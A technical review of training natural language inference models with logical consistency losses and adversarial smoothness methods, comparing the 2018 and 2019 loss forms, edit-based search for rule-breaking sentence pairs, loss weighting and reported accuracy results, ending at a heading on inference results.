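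Li and colleagues counted how often their losses were above zero during the first pass through the training data. With all the labelled data, the symmetry loss was positive for 98.7% of the swapped training pairs and 97.6% of random caption pairs, although the model's answers broke symmetry on only about 18% of similar caption pairs. They take these high rates as a sign that even random sentences are informative. But two probabilities are almost never equal, so the absolute difference in the 2018 form would also be positive nearly everywhere. The size of the loss on pairs like those in the third row is what matters. The three-sentence loss was positive for only 6.8% of random groups, because the product of two probabilities has to exceed a third probability.

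The model could be breaking the rule in the last row. If 0.50 is the highest of the three probabilities for each of the first two pairs, and the model gives the last pair 0.30 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, its answers are entailment, entailment and neutral. The 2019 loss is still zero, since 0.50 × 0.50 is less than 0.30. The 2018 loss can also miss violations, because a label can be the most probable at just over a third, so neither loss can replace counting violations.

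### How hard each loss pushes

Training depends more on a loss's slope than on its size. When the 2018 loss is positive, its slope is 1 for the "if" probability and −1 for the "then" probability, however badly the model breaks the rule. Pryor, Yuan and colleagues criticise this kind of penalty in *Using Domain Knowledge to Guide Dialog Structure Induction* (2024) because it gives a direction but no magnitude, and they replace it with a logarithmic version. In the 2019 symmetry loss, the slope for a probability p has size 1/p, which is 50 when p is 0.02 and 1,000 when p is 0.001. This looks like the "exploding gradient" that *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) lists among the common faults of logical losses.

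The danger is smaller than it looks, because training moves the model's scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Raising the score for a label by a tiny amount raises its probability p by p(1 − p) times that amount. Multiplying by this factor gives the push on each score, where "down" means that training lowers it:

| Rule and probabilities | 2018 loss | 2019 loss |
|---|---|---|
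| Symmetry: 0.94 and 0.02 | 0.056 down, 0.020 up | 0.06 down, 0.98 up |
| Symmetry: 0.02 and 0.001 | 0.020 down, 0.001 up | 0.98 down, 0.999 up |
| Transitivity: 0.96, 0.93, then 0.02 | none, 0.065 down, 0.020 up | 0.04 down, 0.07 down, 0.98 up |

The push from the log form never exceeds 1, so the explosion disappears. The push from the difference form, however, fades as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so it is weakest where the model is most confidently inconsistent. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, for example, the 2018 loss is close to its maximum, but both pushes are only about 0.001.

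The two forms also tend to repair the same violation differently. In the first row, the 2018 loss lowers the confident contradiction about three times as hard as it raises the missing one. The 2019 loss raises the missing contradiction about 16 times as hard as it lowers the confident one. These ratios apply to one pair in isolation. All pairs share the same weights, so the overall effect can differ, and Li and colleagues' model in fact drifted towards neutral answers on random captions.

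The transitivity row shows a further weakness of the minimum. The smaller of 0.96 and 0.93 is 0.93, so only that answer receives a gradient, and the 0.96 could change slightly without affecting the loss. Van Krieken and colleagues call such functions single-passing. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, a tiny change can switch the whole gradient from one answer to the other. Still, the minimum lowers the less confident answer, which is a sensible guess at the one that is wrong.

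The minimum lacks a property that researchers call "shadow-lifting", which means that improving any one condition improves the whole "and". *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that every logic using a minimum or maximum for "and" lacks it. The product has it, but *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no "and" can be shadow-lifting, unaffected by grouping and idempotent all at once. Idempotent means that "A and A" is exactly as true as A. With the product, a statement that is 0.9 true becomes 0.81 true when repeated. This is also why the 2019 loss penalizes chains of entailments only lightly when they are predicted with low confidence.

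### Two ways to repair a violation

In the earlier example of 0.94 and 0.02, either loss falls to zero if the second number rises to 0.94, the first falls to 0.02, or both move to 0.5. Like the yes-or-no check, neither loss shows which answer was wrong. A violation of transitivity can also be repaired in three ways.

Van Krieken and colleagues discuss the same problem with the rule that all ravens are black. If a model classifies an object as a raven that is not black, the object may actually be black, it may not be a raven, both classifications may be wrong, or it may be a real exception to the rule. They argue that "not a raven" is usually the best guess, because the world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than ravens. For symmetry on random captions, the equivalent guess would be that the contradiction prediction is wrong.

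Always making that bet is dangerous, because a model can satisfy any "if" rule by never predicting that the "if" part is true. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trained a small network on points that each had a shape and a colour. They gave it labels for the shapes but not the colours, along with the rule that blue things are circles. The network recognised the colours correctly at first, but by the end of training it classified nothing as blue.

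Their loss came from a different version of "if", $1 - x + xy$, which keeps lowering the probability of the "if" part even when the "then" part is already more probable. The 2018 and 2019 losses stop at that point, which should reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same shortcut as a particular problem when rules provide most of the supervision.

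One remedy from He and colleagues is to square the loss, so that examples with a small loss hardly count. This would work for the 2018 loss, where squaring would reduce the loss on the pair with 0.02 and 0.001 from 0.019 to about 0.0004. It would backfire with the 2019 loss, where the loss on the same harmless pair would rise from 3 to 9. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead adds variables that represent how the model satisfies each rule.

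### Choosing between the forms

Most of the experimental evidence comes from other tasks, and the results conflict. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) trained one network to read handwritten digits and two others to give the last digit of the sum and product of two images. Only the digit reader had labels, so the other two learned from rules such as "if the images show 3 and 4, the sum is 7." With 1,000 labelled digits, the arithmetic networks averaged 88.0% accuracy with the product t-norm and its ratio form of "if", 87.3% with a Gödel version and 75.9% with a Łukasiewicz version. The Gödel version was also unstable unless training began with the product version.

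Van Krieken and colleagues found nearly the reverse, also on handwritten digits. They labelled 1% of the images and added rules such as "if x is a zero and y is the same digit, y is a zero." Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy. When they changed only the formula for "if", adding rules with the ratio form, with logarithms, lowered accuracy to 93.6%, while the Łukasiewicz difference raised it to 96.0%. With the ratio form, 99% of the total gradient went into raising "then" parts, and almost none of that went to "then" parts that were true.

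This is probably because the log form relies heavily on the "if" part. In the arithmetic task, the "if" part came from a digit reader with labels, so raising the "then" part was usually right. In van Krieken and colleagues' task, two random images usually show different digits, so a confident "if" part was often a mistake.

Both situations occur in NLI. When a program swaps the sentences of a labelled contradiction, the human label holds the model's answer for the original pair in place, and the log form pushes its answer for the swapped pair strongly in the right direction. This strong push and the shared scale with cross-entropy are the best arguments for the 2019 loss. When the sentences are two random captions, no label supports the "if" part of the rule. The difference form is safer there because it pushes more gently and mostly doesn't affect pairs that the model already classifies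 as non-contradictory.

Łukasiewicz's "and" is better suited to short rules than its reputation suggests. For n conditions, it is zero unless their average truth exceeds (n − 1)/n. Joining 1,000 training examples this way would require an average above 0.999, which an untrained model cannot reach, so it would learn nothing. Medina Grespan and colleagues therefore had to replace it with a plain sum. But a three-sentence rule has only two conditions, and their probabilities need only add up to more than 1. Training then adjusts both probabilities, whereas the minimum adjusts only the lower one, and the loss ignores chains in which the model is unsure of both conditions. On a digit task with short rules, van Krieken and colleagues got 97.0% accuracy with Łukasiewicz's "and" and "or", compared with about 20% for both the Gödel and product versions in the same set-up. Neither Minervini and Riedel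 nor Li and colleagues tried Łukasiewicz's "and" on NLI.

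## Finding pairs that break the rules and training on them

An inconsistency loss provides no training signal on sentences where the model's predictions already follow the rules, so training needs sentences where they break them. Minervini and Riedel wrote a program that generates such sentences by editing existing ones. A year later, Li and colleagues used large numbers of ordinary sentences without searching for violations.

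### The edit search

A rule such as transitivity has placeholders a, b and c, and the 2018 program looks for actual sentences to put in them. It works in four steps:

1. Sample seed sentences from the training data or from a language model.
2. Make small variants of the seeds. Each variant changes one word, removes one parse subtree or inserts a parse subtree from another sentence. (A parse tree divides a sentence into nested phrases, so a subtree is often a phrase such as "with a red ball".)
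3. Discard the variants that a language model finds implausible.
4. Run the NLI model on the remaining variants, compute the inconsistency loss for each, and keep those with the highest loss.

An edit can easily change the correct label of a pair, as swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" did. A method that copies the old label would then train on a wrong one, but the inconsistency loss doesn't use labels, so the change does no harm here. The program can therefore make edits that would be too drastic for an attack that has to preserve the meaning, as long as the result is a sensible sentence.

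Step 3 is there to ensure this, but the published formula for it seems to contain a slip. The usual measure of implausibility is perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words of a text low probabilities. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Minervini and Riedel describe a ceiling on perplexity, but the constraint they print is

$$\log p_{\mathcal{L}}(S) \le \tau$$

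where $p_{\mathcal{L}}(S)$ is the probability of the sentences and $\tau$ is the threshold. This puts a ceiling on probability, so it would discard the most fluent sentences first. With a positive $\tau$, which their algorithm asks for, it would discard nothing, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Anyone reimplementing the search should require the perplexity to be below $\tau$ instead.

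The search found some real mistakes in DAM. One pair was "A dog swims in the water" and "A dog is swimming outside," where editing raised the symmetry loss from 0.00 to 0.99. With the second sentence as the premise, DAM gave contradiction a probability of 0.99, but in the other order it gave a probability near zero. The contradiction is wrong, since a dog can swim in water outside. The loss doesn't identify which answer is wrong, but in this case training on it mostly corrects the wrong one. If the smaller probability was 0.002, for example, training would push the false contradiction's probability down about five times as hard as it would push the other probability up.

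In another example, DAM's predictions broke transitivity. It correctly predicted that "A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman" entails "A male is getting a drink of water." It also predicted that this second sentence entails "A man is getting a drink of water," which is wrong because the male could be a boy. It correctly did not predict that the first sentence entails the third. The 2018 loss lowers only the less probable of the two predicted entailments, which here was the mistaken one, at 0.93 against 0.96. The loss also pushes the correct third prediction toward entailment, which is the wrong direction, though more weakly.

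Other finds are useless. In one, the program replaced "hungry" with "holding" to produce "A person that is holding," and paired this with a caption about a woman eating a banana as she crosses a street. DAM predicted neutral in one order, with a probability of 0.96, and contradiction in the other, with a probability of 0.90. This breaks rule 4, with a loss of 0.96 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.86. But the fragment has no clear meaning, so neither order has a correct label. At best, the model learns to treat nonsense the same way in both orders. The search also changed a sentence about a school hosting an event to "A dog is hosting an event," which is grammatical but absurd. The language model used to filter out such sentences was a small LSTM network, and a current language model should do this much better.

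The search is also a poor match for the 2018 loss. It looks for pairs whose loss is close to the maximum of 1, where the gradients on the model's scores are smallest. For the two dog sentences, neither gradient can be much more than 0.01. A pair with contradiction probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of only 0.4, but each gradient is 0.21. The gradients of the 2019 logarithmic loss don't shrink in this way, so that loss would suit the search better, though neither study tried the combination.

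### Swapped pairs and random captions

Li and colleagues got their unlabelled sentences from three sources that took less work. The captions came from MS COCO, a large collection of captioned photos. The last two columns give the share of examples with a loss above zero during the first pass through the data, for different amounts of labelled data.

| Source | Size | Rules | 5% of labels | All labels |
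|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training pairs with the sentences swapped | one per labelled pair | symmetry | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Random pairs of captions, in both orders | 100,000 | symmetry | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Random groups of three captions | 100,000 | 5 to 8 | 12.0% | 6.8% |

The caption pairs are simply the first two captions of each group of three, so a single round of sampling supplies both sets.

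Far fewer of these examples actually break a rule. If BERT broke the rules as often as it did on similar captions, roughly 18,000 of 100,000 random pairs would break symmetry, and about 4,500 of 100,000 triples would break at least one of the three-sentence rules.

Swapping the sentences within each training pair also finds many violations. Minervini and Riedel counted 41,190 pairs on which ESIM broke symmetry, out of 549,367 in SNLI's training set, and finding them only required running the model on each pair in both orders. Some of these natural violations are as severe as any the edit search produced. For "Man sitting at a computer" and "The man is not outside running," DAM predicted entailment in one order and contradiction in the other, each with a probability that rounds to 1.

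Neither study ran both methods on the same model, so there is no direct measurement of what the search adds. The search probably adds little for symmetry, because swapped pairs are plentiful and fluent, and a human label supports the model's answer in the original order. An edit search also takes a lot of computation. Testing 100 variants of one pair takes 200 runs of the NLI model, plus the language model's checks, and the 2018 algorithm repeats the search for every batch of training data.

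The case for editing is stronger with the three-sentence rules, because two random captions rarely entail or contradict each other. The "if" part of transitivity held for only about 4% of BERT's random triples, and the same is true of rule 6. Removing a phrase from a caption usually produces a sentence that the caption entails, so removing two phrases in turn gives a chain of three sentences to which transitivity applies almost by construction.

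The share of random examples with a positive loss falls after the first pass, as the model learns to avoid violations, so a fixed sample becomes less and less useful for training. A search runs against the current model, so it can look for the weaknesses that remain.

A compromise that takes little compute is to draw many natural pairs and keep those with the highest loss. Minervini and Riedel used this method to choose pairs for their adversarial test sets, and it yields garbled sentences only if the source already contains them. For training, it would be better to rank the pairs by the size of the loss gradient, for the reason given above.

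Li and colleagues ideally want unlabelled data where the model can learn something from every example. They consider getting such data an open problem because the examples must be both meaningful and difficult. They mention translating sentences into another language and back as a possible source, but did not try it.

### The joint objective

The 2018 method trains on labelled data and adversarial sentences together by solving

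$$\min_{\Theta}\; \left[\, L_{\text{labels}}(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{S} L_{\text{rules}}(S, \Theta) \,\right]$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the labelled data, and $L_{\text{rules}}$ is the inconsistency loss on a group of sentences $S$. The factor $\lambda$ scales the inconsistency loss. The maximum is taken over sentences that pass the plausibility filter. The search looks for sentences that increase the inconsistency loss, and training adjusts $\Theta$ to reduce it.

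Finding the true maximum would mean trying every possible sentence, so in practice the method uses the worst group it can find and alternates between searching and training:

1. Start with a model that has already trained on the labelled data.
2. Take a small batch of labelled pairs.
3. Run the edit search on sentences from the batch, using the model's current weights, to get several groups of adversarial sentences.
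4. Add the cross-entropy loss on the batch to $\lambda$ times the inconsistency loss on those groups.
5. Treat the sentences as fixed, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
6. Go back to step 2 with the next batch.

Minervini and Riedel's formula takes the maximum loss over the groups, and their text says they used the maximum, but their algorithm adds up the losses of all the groups. The sum makes better use of a computationally intensive search because every group affects the weights, not only the worst one in each batch. However, doubling the number of groups then also doubles the influence of the rules unless $\lambda$ is halved.

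The 2019 objective is simpler, because the unlabelled sentences do not change during training:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda_{\text{sym}} L_{\text{sym}} + \lambda_{\text{tran}} L_{\text{tran}}$$

The last term covers all four three-sentence rules, despite its name.

Both objectives keep the labelled loss, and an experiment on a related task suggests what could happen without it. In *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, Yuan and Vlachos (2025) made sentence pairs from the Wikidata knowledge base by swapping the subject and object of a relation. "Country A borders country B" entails its swapped version, while "A is part of B" contradicts its swapped version. The type of relation determines the label, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand.

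A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 51.2% on these pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Yuan and Vlachos trained on the new pairs in four ways, and every method reached 100% with 48 to 400 examples. Performance on MultiNLI fell by 5.8% to 21.5%, depending on the method; ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 11.2%. Their pairs had labels and followed a few simple templates, so the numbers would not apply to rule-based training, but a few hundred narrow examples were enough to harm the model's performance on its original task.

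### How much weight to give the rules

In 2018, Minervini and Riedel took trained models and fine-tuned them for 10 more epochs (passes through the data) with the joint objective. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. Even the largest value is small, because a group with the maximum loss of 1 adds only 0.1 to the total, about as much as a labelled pair whose correct label already has a probability of 0.9.

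In 2019, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the labelled data for three epochs and then for another three with the rules added, at a third of the original learning rate or less. They chose a separate weight for each source of unlabelled sentences:

| Source | 1% of labels | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped training pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random caption pairs | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
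| Random caption triples | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The captions need a very small weight when labels are scarce, partly because the number of caption examples is fixed at 100,000 pairs and 100,000 triples. SNLI and MultiNLI together have about 940,000 training pairs, so 1% of the labels is only about 9,400 pairs, and the caption pairs outnumber them ten to one. The number of swapped pairs scales with the labelled data, so the same weight works however much labelled data is used.

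The lack of human labels on the captions probably also matters. The model can satisfy symmetry on them by no longer predicting contradiction, and a large weight encourages this.

When Li and colleagues raised the weights, accuracy on the development data became much worse, especially for SNLI. They suspect that the larger weights pushed the model's answers on the captions towards neutral, and that SNLI accuracy fell most because its sentences are also photo captions. They say the rules can push every answer to neutral when there is no labelled data at all.

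The triples can cause a different problem when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labels, a model trained on all three sources broke the three-sentence rules slightly more often than one trained on swapped pairs alone. Li and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning the model fitted its training triples too closely.

For a new model, it would make sense to start with swapped training pairs at a weight of about 1, then add unlabelled captions at a much lower weight and raise that weight as long as accuracy doesn't drop. These weights apply only to the logarithmic loss. The 2018 loss cannot exceed 1 for one example of a rule, so the same weight $\lambda$ has a different effect.

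### Accuracy on ordinary test pairs

Training on the rules makes little difference to accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI. Minervini and Riedel reported these test scores for their three models:

| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99% | 81.12% | 63.95% | 66.68% |
| DAM | 86.29% | 86.43% | 73.28% | 73.51% |
| ESIM | 87.25% | 87.55% | 75.22% | 75.80% |

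Every score went up, but most gains were very small. Each test set has about 10,000 pairs, so the standard error of a score near 87% is about a third of a point, which is as large as ESIM's gain on SNLI. Only cBiLSTM's gain of 2.7 points on MultiNLI is clearly too large to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs.

This still doesn't show that the rules caused the improvement. The "after" models had trained for 10 extra epochs, which included the labelled data. cBiLSTM was by far the weakest of the three on MultiNLI, so it may not have finished learning. One could test this by training a copy of the model for the same 10 epochs with $\lambda$ set to zero and comparing the two.

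Minervini and Riedel describe no such control. They report a result for $\lambda = 0$ on one of their adversarial test sets, but they describe it as DAM's accuracy before regularisation, and it equals the 47.4% they give for the original model. They compare a model trained once to one trained again with the rules.

As a control, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT a second time on the labelled data alone, and compared it with a model whose second round included the rules. The scores below are averages over three runs, with SNLI first and MultiNLI second. The last column is for training with all three unlabelled sources.

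| Labels used | Fine-tuned once | Fine-tuned twice | Second round with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7 / 70.1 | 80.3 / 71.0 | 80.6 / 71.1 |
| 5% | 84.6 / 77.2 | 85.3 / 77.4 | 85.4 / 77.2 |
| 20% | 87.8 / 80.6 | 87.9 / 80.7 | 88.1 / 80.9 |
| 100% | 90.1 / 83.5 | 90.3 / 84.0 | 90.2 / 84.2 |

With all the labels, the model's MultiNLI score rose 0.7 points after training with the rules, but the control gained 0.5 points from a second round of ordinary training alone. On SNLI, the model with the rules scored slightly below the control. Leaving out the caption triples gave the best scores, 90.5% and 84.3%, only 0.2 and 0.3 points above the control.

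The same explanation could easily account for the small gains of 2018. It doesn't account for the improvement in consistency, because fine-tuning BERT a second time without the rules left its conditional symmetry violation rate at about 60%.

The results show that the rules can improve consistency without lowering accuracy, but only with some weights. Li and colleagues picked the weights by accuracy on the development data and left out the larger ones that lowered it.

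A model can become much more consistent without getting more answers right. Researchers have offered two explanations, which could both be true. Li and colleagues point out that the test sets don't measure consistency directly. SNLI and MultiNLI score each pair in one order, so a model gets no credit for correcting its answer in the other. Minervini and Riedel suspect that annotators' habits had already inflated the original scores, and training on the rules doesn't reward a model for relying on those habits.

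### Rule losses in large language models

Other researchers soon took the idea beyond NLI. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Asai and Hajishirzi used symmetry and transitivity in 2020 to create extra training questions for a question-answering model, and added a consistency loss. For example, if a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood weathers more, then by transitivity a tsunami leads to more weathering. *GLUECons* (2023), a benchmark for methods that learn from constraints, includes NLI with rules from the 2018 study as one of its tasks.

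Recent work on large language models mostly concerns tasks related to natural language inference, such as judging single statements or drawing conclusions from formal premises. In the most detailed study, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask a model whether statements such as "an albatross is a bird" are true, and train it on rules that connect the answers.

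Their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, treating the model's answers as independent. For "if A, then B", the rule fails only when A is true and B is false, so the loss is

$$-\log\left(1 - p_A(1 - p_B)\right)$$

The expression inside the logarithm equals $1 - p_A + p_A p_B$. He and colleagues' network learned to classify nothing as blue when trained with this version of "if". A model can satisfy it by lowering $p_A$ toward 0, so Calanzone and colleagues also require A to have its known truth value. If A is true, the loss becomes $-\log(p_A p_B)$, which is cross-entropy on the two statements. The known fact serves as a human label, so the method is not label-free, unlike the NLI methods.

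Calanzone and colleagues criticise losses like that of Li and colleagues because two logically equivalent versions of a rule can give different penalties. Symmetry in NLI, for example, is equivalent to rules 3 and 4 together. But if a pair has contradiction probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 in the two orders and a neutral probability of 0.9 in both, the 2019 symmetry loss is 3.0, while the same construction applied to rules 3 and 4 gives zero.

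Their own loss depends only on which combinations of answers a rule allows. For symmetry it would be

$$-\log\left[\,p_C(a,b)\,p_C(b,a) + (1 - p_C(a,b))(1 - p_C(b,a))\,\right]$$

This loss is only 0.02 for the harmless pair, with contradiction probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, but 2.56 for a real violation with 0.94 and 0.02. In the second case, it would push the confident contradiction down by 0.70 and the missing one up by 0.22, correcting the pair in the same direction as the 2018 loss but much more strongly. Its drawback is that it also penalises uncertainty, so two equal probabilities of 0.7 give a loss of 0.54 even though they obey symmetry perfectly. Calanzone and colleagues did not train on NLI pairs, so it is unknown how well the loss would work on them.

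They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on facts and rules from BeliefBank, a dataset of simple statements about animals, plants and objects, and tested it on statements held out of training. The table gives some of their results, with 1 as the best score. Factual accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. The implication score is one minus the conditional violation rate. The negation score is the share of statements for which the model reverses its answer when the statement is negated.

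| Training | Factual accuracy | Implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Facts only, with cross-entropy | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication rule with known facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on implication alone gave a nearly perfect implication score, but the model gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Training on negation alone had the reverse effect, lowering the implication score from 0.45 to 0.14. Only training on both did reasonably well on everything. In NLI, symmetry and the three-sentence rules conflicted less, and models trained on both were generally more consistent than models trained on symmetry alone.

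Cross-entropy training on the facts is the control here, and it shows that extra training alone does not explain the result. However, the gap can narrow with more facts. In a separate experiment with Macaw, a smaller question-answering model, the implication score was 0.92 with the rule loss and 0.82 with cross-entropy when both used 5% of the available facts. Both reached 0.98 with 75% of the facts.

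Calanzone and colleagues also tested the Llama models on EntailmentBank, where several science statements together entail a conclusion, which may then support another conclusion. Models trained on implication or on both rules were more consistent than the original at every chain length, although they were not trained on any data from EntailmentBank. Training on negation alone did not help.

Yadla, in *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*, studies a task closer to NLI, deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. A program applies five logical transformations to problems from the reasoning datasets FOLIO and ProofWriter to produce prompts that look different but mean the same thing. The training objective adds a penalty to cross-entropy when the model represents two equivalent prompts differently. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, this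 lowered the rate of contradictory answers by 19 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without reducing overall accuracy. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning matters for the same reason as the twice-trained BERT does.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) describes a similar loss that penalises a language model when its probabilities differ between equivalent versions of a set of rules. Accuracy on the reworded problems rose from 74.1% to 99.9%, but the loss also suppressed changes in the answer when an altered rule should have changed it. A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a symbolic program checks the answers and supplies the reward, corrected this. An NLI model trained to give the footbridge sentences the same label before and after the swap would also fail to change its answer when it should. The symmetry rule avoids this problem because it applies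 only to contradictions, so the model can still answer entailment in one order and neutral in the other.

Some work on entailment in large language models uses unlabelled data without any rule loss. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues automatically construct counterfactual examples for fine-tuning, to stop models from predicting that a premise entails a hypothesis just because they have memorized the hypothesis as a fact.

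The newest work replaces the differentiable loss with reinforcement learning. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether an AI system's response breaks a set of written rules. A response that breaks any one rule breaks the set, so a judge that sees all the rules at once should agree with its verdicts on the individual rules. With 57 rules, the six models tested were inconsistent on 40–80% of the scenarios, mostly because they were more lenient when they saw the rules together. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a response about giving melatonin to a child broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it judged the whole set.

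Liao and colleagues trained one of the models, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdict on the whole set match the one implied by its earlier rule-by-rule answers. This substantially reduced the inconsistency. As in NLI, the disagreement alone did not show which answer was wrong, so they had to choose one as the target. They say that training the rule-by-rule answers to match the overall verdict would have been equally valid, and that developers should make this choice openly.

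## Making small changes to words or embeddings

A smoothness loss compares the model's predictions on one sentence pair before and after a change too small to alter the meaning. Like a consistency rule, which compares predictions across several sentence pairs, it needs no human labels.

Researchers usually make this small change to the embeddings. The base version of BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 768 numbers, and a program can change each number by any amount, however small.

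### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the standard method, virtual adversarial training (VAT), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). Ordinary adversarial training looks for the small change that moves the model's prediction furthest from the correct label. VAT replaces the correct label with the model's own current prediction, which acts as a "virtual" label.

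The usual measure of how far a prediction has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For original probabilities $p_i$ and new probabilities $q_i$, it is

$$D(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If $x$ stands for the embeddings of a sentence pair and $r$ for a change to them, the worst change of length at most $\epsilon$ is

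$$r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} D\big(p(x),\, p(x+r)\big)$$

and the smoothness loss is the divergence at $r^*$. Finding $r^*$ exactly would take too long, so programs approximate it:

1. Run the model on the pair and store its prediction $p$ as a fixed target.
2. Add a tiny random change to the embeddings.
3. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to that change, and step in the direction that increases the divergence fastest.
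4. If the change is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to fit. This is called projection.
5. Run the model on the changed embeddings, and train the weights to reduce the divergence between the new prediction and $p$.

The random start is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. The gradient there is also zero, so it would give no direction.

Take a toy model with only two numbers in its embedding. For one pair, its scores are 2 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Raising the first number by 0.01 lowers the entailment score by 0.1 and raises the neutral score by 0.1. Raising the second by 0.01 raises only the contradiction score, by 0.1. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.05.

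Suppose the random start raises both numbers by 0.01. The probabilities become 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05, and the gradient is about 0.49 for the first number and 0.08 for the second. A step of length 0.05 along the gradient raises the first number by 0.049 and the second by 0.008. The probabilities are now 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and the divergence is 0.066. Raising only the second number by 0.05 would have given a divergence of only 0.006, so one gradient step was enough to find the direction in which the model's predictions are more sensitive.

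Training then adjusts the weights to reverse the change in the prediction. At the changed point, it pushes the entailment score up by 0.15 and the neutral score down by 0.14, the differences between the two predictions. It would do this even if the correct label were neutral.

The full objective adds this loss, averaged over labelled and unlabelled inputs, to the cross-entropy on the labelled ones. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) say that this takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. They kept the weight on the smoothness loss at 1 in all their experiments and tuned only $\epsilon$.

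### The argument from image research

The name "unsupervised adversarial training" comes from work on images by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Their argument starts from a simple observation. If a model misclassifies a slightly altered image, then either it had already misclassified the original or the alteration changed its answer. Therefore

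$$\text{error on altered images} \;\le\; \text{error on originals} + \text{share of images whose answer can change}$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the correct labels. The second compares the model's answers with each other, so unlabelled images are enough to measure and reduce it. The second term was also larger in practice. One well-known model, which had already had adversarial training, was right on 87% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, but on only 46% of slightly altered versions. Its error on the originals was 13%, so the alterations changed its answer on at least 41% of images.

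Uesato and colleagues trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones. They combined a VAT-style loss with pseudo-labels from a model trained on the labelled images. Accuracy on altered images was 54.1%, compared with 32.5% for the best method that used only the labelled images and 55.5% for a model that had labels for all the images. Even when nearly half the pseudo-labels were wrong, a version that relied on them beat the methods without unlabelled data by 6 to 8 points.

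This argument applies only partly to NLI. The inequality covers inputs that differ very slightly from ordinary ones. The pairs in ANLI are far outside that range, so a model could be perfectly smooth around every SNLI pair and still fail on ANLI.

### Which methods for language use the true label

Several methods apply this idea to pretrained language models. SMART (2020) fine-tunes with the usual cross-entropy loss on labeled examples and adds the VAT smoothness loss, which doesn't need labels. ALUM, also from 2020, uses the same kind of loss during pre-training, when the model learns to predict hidden words in unlabeled text.

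FreeLB is similar but uses the correct label throughout. It searches for the embedding change that most increases the cross-entropy, then trains the model to predict the correct label despite that change. It usually takes two to five search steps and saves computation by also using the gradients from each step to update the weights. If the correct label in the toy example were neutral, FreeLB would push the neutral score up at the changed point, while VAT pushes it down.

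Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, combined the two approaches. Their method (TAT) picks a wrong label for each training pair, favouring mistakes that the model often makes, and changes the embeddings slightly to push the prediction towards that label. If the model often labels entailments as neutral, for example, TAT will usually pick neutral for an entailed pair. TAT needs the correct label to pick a wrong one, but its loss still compares the model's predictions with and without the change, as in SMART.

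*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CreAT, which searches for a change that both increases the cross-entropy and disturbs the model's internal representation of the text. Disturbing the representation doesn't require a label.

| Method | What the search tries to do | Target during training |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, ALUM | move the prediction away from the original prediction | original prediction |
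| FreeLB | move the prediction away from the correct label | correct label |
| TAT | move the prediction towards a common wrong label | original prediction |
| CreAT | move the prediction away from the correct label and disturb the representation | correct label |

In pre-training, the correct label for CreAT is the hidden word, which comes from the text, so this stage needs no human labels.

### Results on inference

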